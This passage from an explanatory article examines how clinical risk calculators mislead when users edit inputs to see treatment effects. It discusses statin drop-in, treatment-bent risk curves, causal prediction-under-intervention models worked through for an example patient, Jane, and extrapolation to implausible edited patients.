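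Suppose that 20% of a group would have an event without statins. If half of them start the drug immediately and it lowers their risk by a quarter, the observed risk is 17.5%. A tool that reduces this figure by a quarter to show the benefit of a statin would give 13.1%, but the correct figure is 15%.

The effect in practice appears to be smaller. In *Prediction of Cardiovascular Disease Risk Accounting for Future Initiation of Statin Treatment* (2021), Xu, Arnold and colleagues studied 1.68 million British patients, about 14% of whom started statins during follow-up. They assumed that statins reduce risk by 25%, as in trials, and estimated what patients' risk would have been without them. With this correction, the average ten-year risk for 65-year-olds rose from 17.3% to 18.5% for men and from 9.9% to 10.4% for women. The proportion at or above the 10% treatment threshold rose from 55.6% to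 57.1% for men and from 33.5% to 34.8% for women. Xu and colleagues concluded that the correction made little difference to treatment decisions under current guidelines, though it might matter more in groups with higher risk or greater statin use.

*Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop‐in* reports a separate analysis of almost three million patients, 5.7% of whom started statins during follow-up. A model that did not account for this underpredicted risk among the patients who did not start statins.

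Drop-in can also change the result of an edit. People with high cholesterol are more likely to start a statin, which brings their event rate closer to that of people with low cholesterol. This makes the cholesterol coefficient too small, so lowering cholesterol in the calculator shows too little benefit. Consistent with this, Xu and colleagues found somewhat higher hazard ratios for total cholesterol after accounting for statins, particularly between ages 60 and 70.

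### Risk curves that treatment has bent

If doctors treat the sickest patients much more aggressively than others, a predicted risk can fall as a laboratory value gets worse. For example, suppose a blood test has four levels, at which the risk of death without treatment is 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. If doctors treat only patients at the highest level, and treatment lowers their risk to 15%, the recorded risks are 10%, 20%, 30% and 15%. Changing a patient's result from the third level to the fourth then halves the predicted risk.

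Lengerich and colleagues looked for such patterns with generalised additive models, which give each input its own risk curve and add the curves together. In their simulations, risk could drop suddenly at a treatment threshold if doctors followed it strictly, but the curve had a hump instead if they followed it only loosely.

The pneumonia data contained a similar pattern for creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Levels above 5 mg/dL indicate advanced kidney dysfunction but were associated with lower mortality. The team found another example in intensive care records from a Boston hospital. In the most recent set, which covered 76,540 hospital stays, mortality risk was highest at creatinine levels of 3 to 5 mg/dL and fell at higher values. Use of continuous dialysis rose sharply at 3 mg/dL and again at 6 mg/dL.

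The healthy range for sodium is 135 to 145 mEq/L. The risk of death began to fall at about 150, where doctors gave more water and electrolytes, and patients above 155 had a lower risk than those at 145. This pattern appeared in all three sets of the hospital's records, which together spanned decades.

A goal-seeking algorithm that used these curves could lower a patient's predicted risk by raising the creatinine or sodium value. Lengerich and colleagues warn that a data-driven system might suggest treatments to increase creatinine. A rule against changing age or sex would not prevent this, because doctors can change creatinine and sodium levels.

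Treatment could plausibly explain these bends, but the evidence is observational. Patients with very high creatinine could also be people on long-term dialysis who came to intensive care for a less dangerous reason. Lengerich and colleagues acknowledge that sparse data may explain some of the sudden jumps.

A flat section of a curve is even harder to interpret. *Association of blood urea nitrogen with 28-day mortality in critically ill patients* reports that the odds of death rose by 23% for each 10 mg/dL increase in blood urea nitrogen, another kidney-related measure, up to 32 mg/dL and then levelled off. The levelling off could be due to treatment, biology, or the study's adjustment for creatinine and a severity score. Whatever the cause, lowering blood urea nitrogen from 80 to 40 mg/dL in a model with this curve would hardly change the prediction, even if the treatment that lowered it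 saved the patient's life.

### When an edit can come close to a trial result

Input editing can sometimes give a reasonable estimate of a treatment effect. This is most likely under the following conditions:

- The model's other inputs cover the main confounders for the treatment in question.
- The treatment acts mainly through the edited input, and the user also updates any other inputs that it changes.
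- The way patients entered the development data has not created a false link between the input and the outcome.
- The data include similar patients at both the old and the new values.
- The edit represents a specific treatment, and the benefit appears within the period that the model covers.
- Few patients in the data started relevant treatments later, or the developers accounted for those who did.

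The cholesterol edit that Hingorani and Vallance compared with a statin trial meets these conditions better than most. The Framingham equations already included age, sex, smoking and blood pressure. Statins work largely by lowering cholesterol, and the program's users could also enter the small rise in HDL. Most of the follow-up behind the equations took place before statins were in use, so few participants started taking them during the study. The PREDICT medication edit fails the first two conditions because it omits the reason for the prescription and leaves blood pressure unchanged.

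Randomisation better supports the first condition. Randomised trials assign treatment by chance, so the groups are similar on average even in characteristics that nobody measured. Van Geloven and colleagues consider trials the only setting in which ordinary prediction methods may give a patient's risk under each option. A model fitted to trial data could therefore include the assigned treatment as an input, and switching it would have a causal meaning. However, trials are often small and exclude many kinds of patients, and a treatment's long-term effect is harder to estimate when people stop taking it.

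With observational data, no calculation can confirm that the inputs cover all the important confounders. Developers have to argue for this from medical knowledge, separately for each input that users can change. Some decisions do not require this argument. Sperrin and colleagues give the example of palliative care, where patients and families may want to know what is likely to happen even if nobody intends to change the risk.

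## Models built to predict risk under an intervention

To compare treatments, a what-if tool has to estimate how often the outcome would occur among patients like this one if all of them received the same treatment. Statisticians call this prediction under intervention and write its target as

E[Y(a) | X]

X is the patient's characteristics at the time of the decision, and a is a treatment option, such as starting a statin today and taking it for ten years. Y(a) is the outcome under that option, which the previous section wrote as Y^a. Because the outcome is either 1 or 0, its average, E, is an absolute risk. The tool needs this risk for each option, and the difference between the risks is the absolute benefit.

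Luijken, Morzywołek and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-based decision making*, call the risk predicted under an intervention "individualized" rather than "individual" because it still describes a group of similar people. They also avoid the common name "counterfactual prediction" because the outcome is still in the future when the doctor makes the prediction, and the patient may still choose the option being considered.

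Developers have to define the options precisely. Luijken and colleagues use the example of a woman with a high-risk pregnancy who is going into labour, and the risk of serious harm to her or the baby within 72 hours. "Vaginal delivery" could mean that she has no caesarean whatever happens, that doctors begin with a vaginal delivery and perform a caesarean later if they normally would, or that they perform one as soon as the baby's heart rate becomes abnormal. The risk may be different under each plan.

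### Where the treatment effect comes from

Lin, Sperrin and colleagues (2021) screened about 5,000 papers for *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* and found only 13 that met their criteria. Three added treatment effects from trials or other outside sources to a prediction model. The other ten estimated the risk and the treatment effect from the same observational data.

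The simplest way to add a trial effect is to multiply the predicted risk by the relative risk from the trial. The Million Hearts tool does this for heart attacks and strokes, using the pooled cohort equations for the baseline risk. *Estimating Longitudinal Risks and Benefits From Cardiovascular Preventive Therapies Among Medicare Patients* (Lloyd-Jones, Huffman and colleagues, 2017) explains that the tool then projects how the risk would change if the patient started proven therapies and kept to them. At later visits it updates the risk based on the patient's response. The US agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, funded the tool to help practices treat patients whose ten-year risk is above 30%, according to the American College of Cardiology's *New Risk Assessment Tool May Better Predict Dynamic Risk of Heart Disease* (2016).

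Developers can also build treatment effects from trials into the model. PREDICT Breast, a British model unrelated to the New Zealand PREDICT, estimates survival after surgery for early breast cancer. Its developers fixed the treatment coefficients at values from trials and estimated the rest of the model from cancer registry records. This avoids confounding by indication, which arises in registry data because doctors tend to give chemotherapy to women with more dangerous tumours. PREDICT Breast shows survival at 10 and 15 years and the absolute benefit of chemotherapy, hormone therapy, trastuzumab (an antibody drug) and bisphosphonates (bone-protecting drugs). Anglia Ruskin University's *New model could reduce reliance on chemotherapy* reports that more than 40,000 clinicians and their patients use it each month.

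Where no suitable trial exists, researchers can try to estimate the effect from patient records. A common method is inverse probability weighting, which gives each person a weight of one divided by the probability of the treatment they actually received, given their characteristics. People whose treatment was unusual for someone like them count for more. In the previous section's invented example, a blood pressure drug lowered everyone's risk by a fifth but looked harmful because doctors gave it mostly to people with a hypertension diagnosis. If the diagnosis is on record, weighting corrects the comparison:

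| | People | Probability of the treatment they received | Weight | Weighted number | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the drug, diagnosis | 450 | 90% | 1.11 | 500 | 16% |
| On the drug, no diagnosis | 50 | 10% | 10 | 500 | 8% |
| Not on the drug, diagnosis | 50 | 10% | 10 | 500 | 20% |
| Not on the drug, no diagnosis | 450 | 90% | 1.11 | 500 | 10% |

After weighting, half of each treatment group has the diagnosis. The average risk is 12% on the drug and 15% off it, which gives the correct relative risk of 0.8.

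The method works only if the records contain the confounders. If they omitted the diagnosis, everyone in the example would appear to have a 50% chance of receiving the drug, every weight would be 2, and the misleading comparison of 15.2% with 11.0% would remain. Weighting also becomes unstable when positivity nearly fails. If only one of the 500 people without the diagnosis took the drug, that person would have a weight of 500, and whether they had a heart attack could completely change the result.

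### Five interventions in the New Zealand records

In *Making predictions under interventions*, Lin, Poppe and colleagues (2024) compared input editing with both of these routes. They refitted the New Zealand PREDICT model to data from 453,451 people aged 30 to 74 and estimated five-year cardiovascular risk under five interventions: quitting smoking, lowering blood pressure without drugs, starting blood pressure medication, lowering cholesterol without drugs, and starting cholesterol medication.

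The input edits changed "current smoker" to "ex-smoker", lowered a high systolic pressure to 130 mm Hg, or lowered a high ratio of total to HDL cholesterol to 3.5. The edits for the drugs switched the medication input to "yes" and also entered the lower pressure or ratio, which is more careful than changing the medication input alone.

For the weighting approach, Lin and colleagues used the 110,250 people who returned for another assessment within two years. Of the 18,258 smokers among them, 2,019 had quit by that visit. They compared later cardiovascular events in those who had quit and those who still smoked, with weights based on age, sex, ethnicity, deprivation, family history, existing illnesses, blood pressure, cholesterol and medication. The people who returned were less healthy than those who did not (29% had diabetes, compared with 5%), so they added a further set of weights to adjust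 for who returned. They then multiplied each patient's PREDICT risk by the resulting relative risk.

The third approach multiplied the same PREDICT risk by a published relative risk from the Million Hearts work. The table shows the median five-year risk in the patients concerned, with the relative risk in brackets.

| Intervention | Current risk | Input editing | Weighting | Published effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
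| Quit smoking | 3.89% | 2.46% (0.63) | 2.73% (0.70) | 2.84% (0.73) |
| Lower systolic pressure without drugs | 4.88% | 3.68% (0.70) | 4.54% (0.93) | 3.18% (0.65) |
| Start blood pressure medication | 3.91% | 3.93% (1.12) | 4.53% (1.16) | 2.85% (0.73) |
| Lower cholesterol ratio without drugs | 3.06% | 2.24% (0.73) | 2.78% (0.91) | 2.29% (0.75) |
| Start cholesterol medication | 2.79% | 1.99% (0.71) | 2.85% (1.02) | 2.09% (0.75) |

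The approaches agree most closely on smoking, where quitting lowers the median risk from 3.9% to between 2.5% and 2.8%. Lin and colleagues suggest that input editing and weighting gave similar results because the PREDICT inputs include many of the confounders. Input editing still gives the largest benefit, at 1.4 percentage points compared with 1.05 for the published effect. If the published effect is right, a doctor who edits the smoking field would overstate the median benefit by about a third.

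The estimated benefit of lowering blood pressure without drugs ranges from 0.3 to 1.7 points, and both ends of that range have problems. The weighting analysis compared people who reached 130 mm Hg with everyone else, including those who came down to 135, so it probably underestimates the benefit. The published relative risk of 0.65 applies to each 10 mm Hg reduction and comes from people taking medication. Lin and colleagues applied it once to every patient, whether the reduction needed was 10 mm Hg or 40.

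For starting blood pressure medication, only the published effect lowered the predicted risk. Lin and colleagues consider an increase implausible and conclude that it "almost certainly reflects residual confounding", or confounding that remains after adjustment. Their weights accounted for the blood pressure reading and about a dozen other characteristics. But a doctor who sees two patients with a reading of 150 may prescribe the drug to the one with high readings at home or early kidney damage, and PREDICT records neither. Weighting cannot correct for differences that are missing from the data, a problem that randomised trials avoid.

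Input editing was subject to the same confounding. When Lin and colleagues changed only the medication input, the relative risk was 1.41. Also setting blood pressure to 130 offset part of the confounding, leaving an average relative risk of 1.12.

The weighted estimates are also very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for quitting smoking runs from 0.20 to 1.20, and the one for starting blood pressure medication from 0.69 to 1.62. All five intervals include both 1 (no effect) and the published effect. The New Zealand data are therefore consistent with the trials but too imprecise to replace them.

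Lin and colleagues recommend trying all the approaches, reporting the range of results and investigating any disagreement, since each depends on different assumptions. Agreement would not prove the results correct, because nobody knows the true effects in these patients. Lin and colleagues would use input editing only with "extreme caution", after checking the particular edit against trial results, as Hingorani and Vallance did for cholesterol. All three approaches also start from the risk under usual care, which includes treatment drop-in.

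### Jane's risk at two visits

Multiplying a risk by a trial effect works for a single decision, but many patients are assessed more than once. People in UK primary care, for example, should have a cardiovascular risk assessment every five years. Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) developed models that give consistent answers from one visit to the next in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*. They fitted the models on half of the records of two million women and two million men in the UK, and evaluated them on the other half.

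The example patient, Jane, is 65 and has type 2 diabetes, a systolic pressure of 140 mm Hg, a BMI of 30 and a non-HDL cholesterol (total cholesterol minus HDL) of 5 mmol/L. An ordinary model, fitted without causal constraints, gives her a ten-year cardiovascular risk of 17.68% on antihypertensives (blood pressure drugs) and 15.32% off them. The drugs falsely appear to raise her risk, as they did in the New Zealand data.

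The treatment offset model replaces the misleading coefficient with one from trials, as PREDICT Breast does. An offset is a term whose coefficient the developers set in advance. Sperrin and colleagues averaged trial relative risks of 0.84 for coronary heart disease and 0.64 for stroke, and converted the result to a hazard ratio of about 0.72. Jane's predicted risk is now 12.79% on treatment and 17.25% off it, so the drug lowers her predicted risk by about 4.5 percentage points.

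Suppose Jane starts the tablets and returns three months later with a systolic pressure of 120 and no other changes. When her doctor enters the new pressure, the treatment offset model gives a risk of 11.05% on treatment and 14.96% off it. Jane has done what the first prediction assumed, so her risk on treatment should still be about 12.79%.

The model counts part of the drug's benefit twice. The hazard ratio of 0.72 is the drug's total effect, which already includes the benefit of lower blood pressure. Entering 120 instead of 140 then lowers the risk again through the blood pressure coefficient. The figure for being off treatment is also misleading, because if Jane stopped the tablets, her blood pressure would probably rise again and her risk would return to about 17%.

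PREDICT Breast largely avoids this problem because doctors use it at only one point in care, just after surgery. Sperrin and colleagues recommend the treatment offset model for similar situations, where there are a few treatments with known effects and the calculation does not need to be repeated.

### Using the blood pressure from before treatment

The unexposed mediator model removes the double counting by using the patient's blood pressure without the drug as its input. Blood pressure is the mediator, and "unexposed" means not exposed to the drug. For Jane, the doctor enters 140 at every visit, even after the tablets have lowered her blood pressure to 120. At both visits, the model predicts a risk of 13.01% on treatment and 17.54% off it.

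Adding causal effects to the model does not measurably worsen calibration. Sperrin and colleagues report the integrated calibration index, the average gap between predicted risk and the observed risk on a calibration curve. For women, it is 0.001 (0.1 percentage points) for the ordinary, treatment offset and unexposed mediator models. For the models with causal effects, the "observed" risk includes an adjustment for treatment that assumes those effects are correct.

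The model needs a blood pressure from before treatment, and many records lack one. Among patients already on antihypertensives, it was missing for 37% of women and 34% of men, and Sperrin and colleagues had to estimate it from the patients' other data. Carrying an old reading forward assumes that the patient's untreated pressure would have stayed the same, although blood pressure often rises with age.

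Using the old reading also discards information about how well the treatment has worked. If Jane's pressure had remained at 140 on the tablets, the model would still give her 13.01%. The method soon becomes impractical with more treatments. For a patient taking a statin and an antihypertensive while on a diet, the model would need untreated values for blood pressure, cholesterol and weight.

### Working through the risk factors

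The modifiable risk factor model lets users consider any treatment or lifestyle change, provided they can specify its effect on blood pressure, BMI and non-HDL cholesterol. Its coefficients for these three inputs come from published causal estimates instead of the patient records. Each additional 1 mm Hg of systolic pressure multiplies the hazard by 1.025, each 1 mmol/L of non-HDL cholesterol by 1.214, and each unit of BMI by about 1.022.

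These are direct effects, so each one excludes any benefit that comes through the other two risk factors. For example, published evidence suggests that a 1 mmol/L rise in non-HDL cholesterol multiplies the hazard by 1.222 in total, but also raises systolic pressure by about 0.27 mm Hg. That rise in pressure multiplies the hazard by 1.0067, so the direct effect is 1.222 divided by 1.0067, or 1.214. A model that used the total effect and also entered the change in pressure would count the benefit from lower pressure twice.

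The model gives Jane a starting risk of 18.71%. If her systolic pressure falls to 120, the risk is 11.95%, and if it falls only to 130, the risk is 14.99%. At the next visit, the doctor enters Jane's new pressure. If the treatment worked as expected, the new prediction matches the one from the first visit. If it did not, the new prediction is higher.

A statin changes all three inputs. Sperrin and colleagues estimate that it lowers non-HDL cholesterol by 1.33 mmol/L and systolic pressure by 2.62 mm Hg, and raises BMI by 0.33. Together these changes multiply the hazard by 0.73, which lowers Jane's risk to 14.05%. As a check, they converted this hazard ratio to a relative risk of 0.748 and compared it with 0.75 from an overview of trials. The agreement is reassuring, but the check is only partly independent because the cholesterol coefficient also comes from trials of cholesterol-lowering treatment.

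The same check was less successful for antihypertensives. The model's approach implied relative risks for stroke of 0.71 to 0.85, depending on how far the drugs lower blood pressure, compared with 0.64 in the trial overview. Sperrin and colleagues therefore provide no general setting for starting an antihypertensive, so users must enter the fall in blood pressure they expect.

That choice strongly affects the result. In an analysis of trials that they cite, active treatment lowered systolic pressure by an average of 5.1 mm Hg more than placebo. Jane's fall of 20 mm Hg is about four times as large. With a fall of 5.1 mm Hg, her predicted risk would fall only to about 16.7%.

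### Knock-on effects of losing weight

In the previous section's example, the calculator underestimated the benefit of a man's weight loss because the user edited only his BMI. Sperrin and colleagues handle this with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from BMI to blood pressure and non-HDL cholesterol as well as directly to cardiovascular disease. For each one-unit fall in BMI, non-HDL cholesterol falls by 0.104 mmol/L and systolic pressure by 0.7 mm Hg.

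These figures come from Mendelian randomisation, which uses inherited genetic differences as a natural experiment. Some people carry variants that make them slightly heavier. Because inheritance is largely a matter of chance, researchers can use those variants to estimate the effects of weight itself. The estimates reflect small, lifelong differences in weight, so they may not match the effects of a diet that starts at 65.

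If a diet lowers Jane's BMI from 30 to 25, the knock-on effects are a fall of 0.52 mmol/L in non-HDL cholesterol and 3.5 mm Hg in systolic pressure. The three changes multiply the hazard as follows:

- BMI: 1.0215 to the power of −5, or 0.90
- Non-HDL cholesterol: 1.214 to the power of −0.52, or 0.90
- Systolic pressure: 1.025 to the power of −3.5, or 0.92

The product is about 0.75, and about 60% of the reduction on the logarithmic scale comes from the knock-on effects. This lowers Jane's risk from 16.88%, her starting risk in the final model below, to 12.9%. Sperrin and colleagues report 15.20% for this diet, but that does not follow from the effects they list. Their figure is close to the 15.3% that the change in BMI alone would give, so it may omit the knock-on effects.

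### Why the benefit stops at 120, 25 and 2.6

In the modifiable risk factor model, lowering systolic pressure below 120 mm Hg, BMI below 25 or non-HDL cholesterol below 2.6 mmol/L does not reduce predicted risk any further. The blood pressure term, for instance, uses the number of mm Hg above 120, or zero if the reading is lower. A patient at 110 therefore has the same predicted risk as an otherwise identical patient at 120.

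Sperrin and colleagues chose these cut-offs because they match British targets for people without cardiovascular disease and because evidence is mixed on whether lower values bring further benefit. Without a cut-off, each further fall of 20 mm Hg would reduce the predicted hazard by almost 40%, even at pressures low enough to make a patient faint. The algorithm in the first section lowered a hypothetical smoker's systolic pressure to 53 mm Hg to reach a target risk. In this model, lowering it below 120 mm Hg would not reduce the predicted risk any further.

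The lowest risk the model can predict for Jane is therefore 6.94%, with all three values at their cut-offs. Sperrin and colleagues describe reaching these levels through diet, exercise and medication as optimistic.

Fixing the coefficients and flattening the risk below the cut-offs worsens calibration. The average gap rises from 0.1 percentage points to 0.5 for women and 0.6 for men. Half a point is considerable in these data, because the median age is about 35 and most people that young have a very low risk. For a tenth of the women, the gap is at least 1.4 points. Blood pressure accounts for most of the problem, because fixing only that coefficient produces an average gap of 0.4 points in women. Discrimination hardly changes, with a C statistic of 0.868 compared with 0.869 for the ordinary model.

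### Separating the starting risk from the change

The two-component model restores the calibration by using separate coefficients for baseline risk and for later changes. A baseline model, fitted to predict as well as possible, estimates the patient's risk at the first visit. It can use any predictor that helps, including whether the patient already takes antihypertensives. An intervention component then applies the causal hazard ratios from the modifiable risk factor model, but only to changes since that visit.

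In the ordinary model, a single antihypertensive coefficient reflects both which patients take the drug and what the drug does. In this model, past drug use can raise the baseline prediction while a future fall in blood pressure still lowers the predicted risk. The average calibration gap is back to 0.1 points, and the C statistic for women is 0.871.

Jane's baseline risk is 16.88%, so her chance of staying free of cardiovascular disease for ten years is 0.8312. The effect of lowering her systolic pressure by 20 mm Hg can be worked out by hand. Dividing by 1.025 twenty times gives

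1.025^(−20) = 0.610

and raising her event-free probability to that power gives

1 − 0.8312^0.610 = 1 − 0.893 = 10.7%

Sperrin and colleagues report 10.74%, using a less rounded hazard ratio. The arithmetic is the same as in the ordinary what-if edit in the first section, but the 1.025 comes from trials of blood pressure treatment rather than from comparing patients who happened to have different blood pressures.

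The table compares the models for Jane. The last column assumes that she returns with a systolic pressure of 120 and no other changes.

| Model | Without treatment | With treatment, first visit | With treatment, second visit | Average calibration gap, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.32% | 17.68% | not reported | 0.1 points |
| Treatment offset | 17.25% | 12.79% | 11.05% | 0.1 points |
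| Unexposed mediator | 17.54% | 13.01% | 13.01% | 0.1 points |
| Modifiable risk factor | 18.71% | 11.95% | 11.95% | 0.5 points |
| Two-component | 16.88% | 10.74% | 10.74% | 0.1 points |

The last two models differ from the two above them partly because they describe different treatments. The treatment offset and unexposed mediator models apply the average effect of an antihypertensive, while the others assume a fall in blood pressure of exactly 20 mm Hg.

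The two-component model can also combine a change that has already happened with one that Jane is considering. Suppose she loses weight and returns with a BMI of 25 and a non-HDL cholesterol of 4 mmol/L, but her systolic pressure is still 140. Her risk is now 12.80%. If she then took an antihypertensive that lowered her pressure to 130, her risk would fall to 10.18%.

The software has to keep the values from the first visit to make these calculations. This can cause trouble if records go missing when a patient moves to another practice, or if developers update the baseline model. The date of the first visit is also arbitrary. If two women are identical today, but one had a systolic pressure of 140 at her first visit and the other had 120, the model may give them different risks. The model also treats every later change as the result of an intervention, including a rise in blood pressure that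 comes with age. Sperrin and colleagues recommend accepting these complications only when the gain in accuracy is large enough to matter.

The Million Hearts tool has a similar structure, with a standard baseline prediction that is adjusted for later treatment. Sperrin and colleagues add a correction for treatment drop-in and a diagram to account for knock-on effects, and they let users enter interventions that the developers did not anticipate.

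Researchers developed methods for predicting risk under an intervention for CHARIOT, the Cardiovascular Health Assessment and Risk-based Intervention Optimisation Tool. The University of Manchester's *CHARIOT* project, which ran from July 2023 to December 2024, aimed to put the tool in the health record that patients can see. A separate project, CARRIER, is combining a prediction-under-intervention model with online coaching. Its protocol, *Optimizing Cardiovascular Risk Management in Primary Care Using a Personalized eCoach Solution*, describes a six-month before-and-after study of 100 apparently healthy people.

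### What has to be true for the predictions to be right

A treatment effect from a trial has to be transportable, meaning that it also applies to the patients who will use the tool. It may not apply to them if the trial participants were healthier, took their tablets more reliably or received a stronger drug. The effect is uncertain even within the trials. The 95% confidence interval for the published smoking effect runs from 0.62 to 0.85, so the risk for the median smoker in New Zealand could fall from 3.89% to anywhere between 2.4% and 3.3%. This range is wider than the differences between Lin and colleagues' three approaches. Sperrin and colleagues' models use a single value for each effect, so their predictions do not include this uncertainty.

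The average hazard ratio or odds ratio across a whole trial can differ from the ratio among patients with the same characteristics, even without confounding. Suppose half the participants have an untreated risk of 20% and half have 80%, and treatment multiplies everyone's odds by 0.25. The risks fall to 5.9% and 50%, and the average falls from 50% to 27.9%. The odds ratio calculated from these averages is 0.39. A model that predicts risk from detailed characteristics needs the ratio of 0.25, but trials often report only the overall ratio. Sperrin and colleagues acknowledge that many of the effects they used may be biased in this way.

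The causal diagram must also be correct. Every route from an intervention to cardiovascular disease must either pass through one of the three risk factors or appear as a separate direct effect. Sperrin and colleagues assume that statins work entirely through the three risk factors, though they also tested a version with a 20% larger total effect. They left out some arrows because they found no evidence for them, which is a weaker reason than having evidence that the effects do not exist. The model also assumes that the effects multiply and that no effect changes the size of another. Jane's best possible result in the two-component model, 6.22%, depends heavily on this assumption because it combines large changes in all three risk factors.

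Finally, a given change in a risk factor must bring the same benefit however the patient achieves it, which is a form of the consistency condition in the previous section. If a drug lowers systolic pressure by 10 mm Hg and cuts risk by a fifth through that change, then losing weight or eating less salt must also cut risk by a fifth for the same 10 mm Hg, apart from any benefit through other routes. This assumption lets the model cover lifestyle changes that no large trial has tested. It is plausible for many treatments, but not when illness causes the change. If heart failure lowers a patient's blood pressure and a doctor enters the new value at a follow-up visit, the model would predict a lower risk even though the patient has become seriously ill.

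## How an edited patient can fall outside the range of real patients

Even a model with sound treatment effects gives a meaningless answer if the values the user enters don't match any real person. The software still returns a risk between 0% and 100%, because it applies its formula to any set of numbers. An edited record can contain contradictory values, combine values that no living person could have, or describe someone this patient could never become. It can also describe a kind of patient too rare in the development data for the model to predict their risk reliably.

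### Contradictory, impossible, unreachable and rare patients

Contradictions are the easiest of these faults to prevent. A man who is 1.75 m tall and weighs 95 kg has a BMI of 31.0. If a model has separate inputs for weight and BMI and the user lowers only the weight, to 80 kg, the record still has a BMI of 31.0 instead of 26.1. Software can avoid this by calculating BMI from height and weight.

Consistent edits are much harder when a model has many inputs derived from the same measurement. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) predicted deaths in intensive care from each patient's first 48 hours of data. They turned each type of measurement into 42 inputs: six statistics, including the minimum, maximum and mean, for each of seven time periods. A user who raised a period's mean above its maximum would create a contradiction, and a consistent edit would have to change most of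 the 42 inputs.

Some combinations of values are also impossible because of how the body works. The pH of blood depends on the balance between bicarbonate and carbon dioxide. With bicarbonate at 12 mmol/L and carbon dioxide at a pressure of 40 mm Hg, the pH is about 7.1, which is dangerously acidic. If a user changes only the pH, to a normal 7.4, the three values can no longer occur together. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which tests how well language models explain their own behaviour, reports that an earlier method of editing records produced medically inconsistent patients from data on breast cancer recurrence. The study tied its own edits to the real data instead.

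A lifelong smoker cannot become someone who has never smoked. With the QRISK3 hazard ratios from the first section, changing a man from heavy smoker to non-smoker lowers the hazard by 55%, while changing him to former smoker lowers it by 45%. Comparing the non-smoker record with the development data would not reveal that the change is impossible for this patient, because many people of the same age have never smoked.

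A scenario is plausible if the edited patient's values could occur together in a real person. It is also actionable if this particular patient could reach those values through a known treatment or change. Changing a smoker to a never-smoker in the record gives a plausible scenario but not an actionable one, because the patient cannot undo having smoked.

Even a plausible and actionable scenario may have too few similar patients in the development data. Ulmer and colleagues give the example of covid-19, when hospitals saw patients with combinations of symptoms that might not have appeared in any earlier data. A model would still have produced a risk estimate for each of them.

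Hand-written rules can flag some implausible patients, but they also flag real patients who are rare. *Unknown is not normal* (2026) tested software for clinical risk scores on 1,200 synthetic cases, with each characteristic sampled independently. Two rules flagged 12 cases as clinically implausible. One covered people under 40 with atherosclerotic disease (narrowed arteries) or at least three risk factors, and the other covered people with established atherosclerotic disease but no risk factors. Doctors do see both kinds of patient, though not often.

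### Why limits on each field are not enough

Limiting each slider to the range found in the data does not guarantee that an edited patient is realistic. Beretta (2026), in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, describes a tool with this limit, demonstrated on loan applications and wine samples. It divides each input's range into equal steps and colours the slider by the model's prediction at each step, with everything else unchanged. Beretta acknowledges that users can reach combinations that the interface permits but that make no sense in practice. Even a single slider can include unrealistic values, because evenly spaced steps can fall in the gap between an outlier and everyone else, as *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) points out.

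As an invented example, suppose systolic blood pressure averages 130 mm Hg with a standard deviation of 15, diastolic pressure averages 80 with a standard deviation of 10, and the correlation between them is 0.7. A tool that allows values within three standard deviations of each mean accepts any systolic pressure from 85 to 175 and any diastolic pressure from 50 to 110.

The Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account. For two standardised values its square is

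D² = (z1² − 2ρz1z2 + z2²) / (1 − ρ²)

Here z1 and z2 are the numbers of standard deviations from the average, and ρ is the correlation. When the correlation is positive, the middle term reduces the distance if both values are on the same side of average and increases it if they are on opposite sides. D² is (4 − 5.6 + 4)/0.51 = 4.7 for a patient at (+2, +2) and (4 + 5.6 + 4)/0.51 = 26.7 for a patient at (+2, −2).

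| Blood pressure | Standardised values | Passes both field limits? | D² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160/100 | (+2, +2) | Yes | 4.7 |
| 160/60 | (+2, −2) | Yes | 26.7 |
| 100/100 | (−2, +2) | Yes | 26.7 |

If the two pressures follow a joint normal distribution (a bell curve in two dimensions), 99% of people have a D² below 9.2. By this measure, about one person in ten is further from the average than the patient at 160/100, but only about one in 600,000 is further from it than the other two patients.

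A single edit can take a patient past the cut-off. If the patient starts at 160/100 and the user lowers only the systolic pressure to 100, the result is 100/100, which would mean that the pressure does not rise when the heart beats. Lowering both pressures, to 130/80, gives an average patient with a D² of zero. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, likewise criticise popular methods of explaining models for changing one input while ignoring its links to the others, which forces the model to predict where it has little or no data.

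D² gives blood pressures of 160/60 and 100/100 the same score, even though 160/60 can occur in older people with stiff arteries. D² measures how rare a combination would be if the data followed a particular distribution, and real blood pressures don't follow it exactly.

The same calculation works for any number of inputs:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

The vector x holds the patient's values, μ holds the averages, and the matrix Σ records how much each input varies and how each pair varies together.

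### What models do beyond their data

A prediction for a combination of inputs that the development data do not cover is an extrapolation. Different models extrapolate in different ways.

A regression model extends its fitted line or curve beyond the data it was fitted to. In *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, King and Zeng (2006) use the example of a linear model in which one more year of education adds $1,000 to a person's annual income. The same model implies that 50 more years would add $50,000. King and Zeng point out that the answers become unreliable somewhere between one year and 50, but standard statistical software output does not show where.

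Error becomes more likely outside the range of the data because models that fit the data about equally well can disagree there. For example, two models might both predict an 18% risk for an invented patient with a systolic pressure of 140 mm Hg. The first multiplies the hazard by 1.14 for each 20 mm Hg increase. The second adds a slight curve by also multiplying the hazard by exp(0.03u²), where u is the distance from 140 in steps of 20 mm Hg. Between 110 and 170, the two hazards differ by at most 7%, so data from that range might not show which model is better. If the user lowers the pressure to 120, the models predict risks of 16.0% and 16.4% respectively, but at 60 they predict 11.1% and 17.3%.

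King and Zeng proved a general limit on this disagreement. For two models g1 and g2, an edited case x and a point X* in the middle of the data,

|g1(x) − g2(x)| ≤ (L1 + L2) × distance(x, X*) + |g1(X*) − g2(X*)|

L1 and L2 limit how steeply each model's predictions can change. The last term is close to zero because both models fit well at X*, so the largest possible disagreement grows in proportion to the distance from the data. The models may still agree far from the data, but their good fit at X* does not guarantee it.

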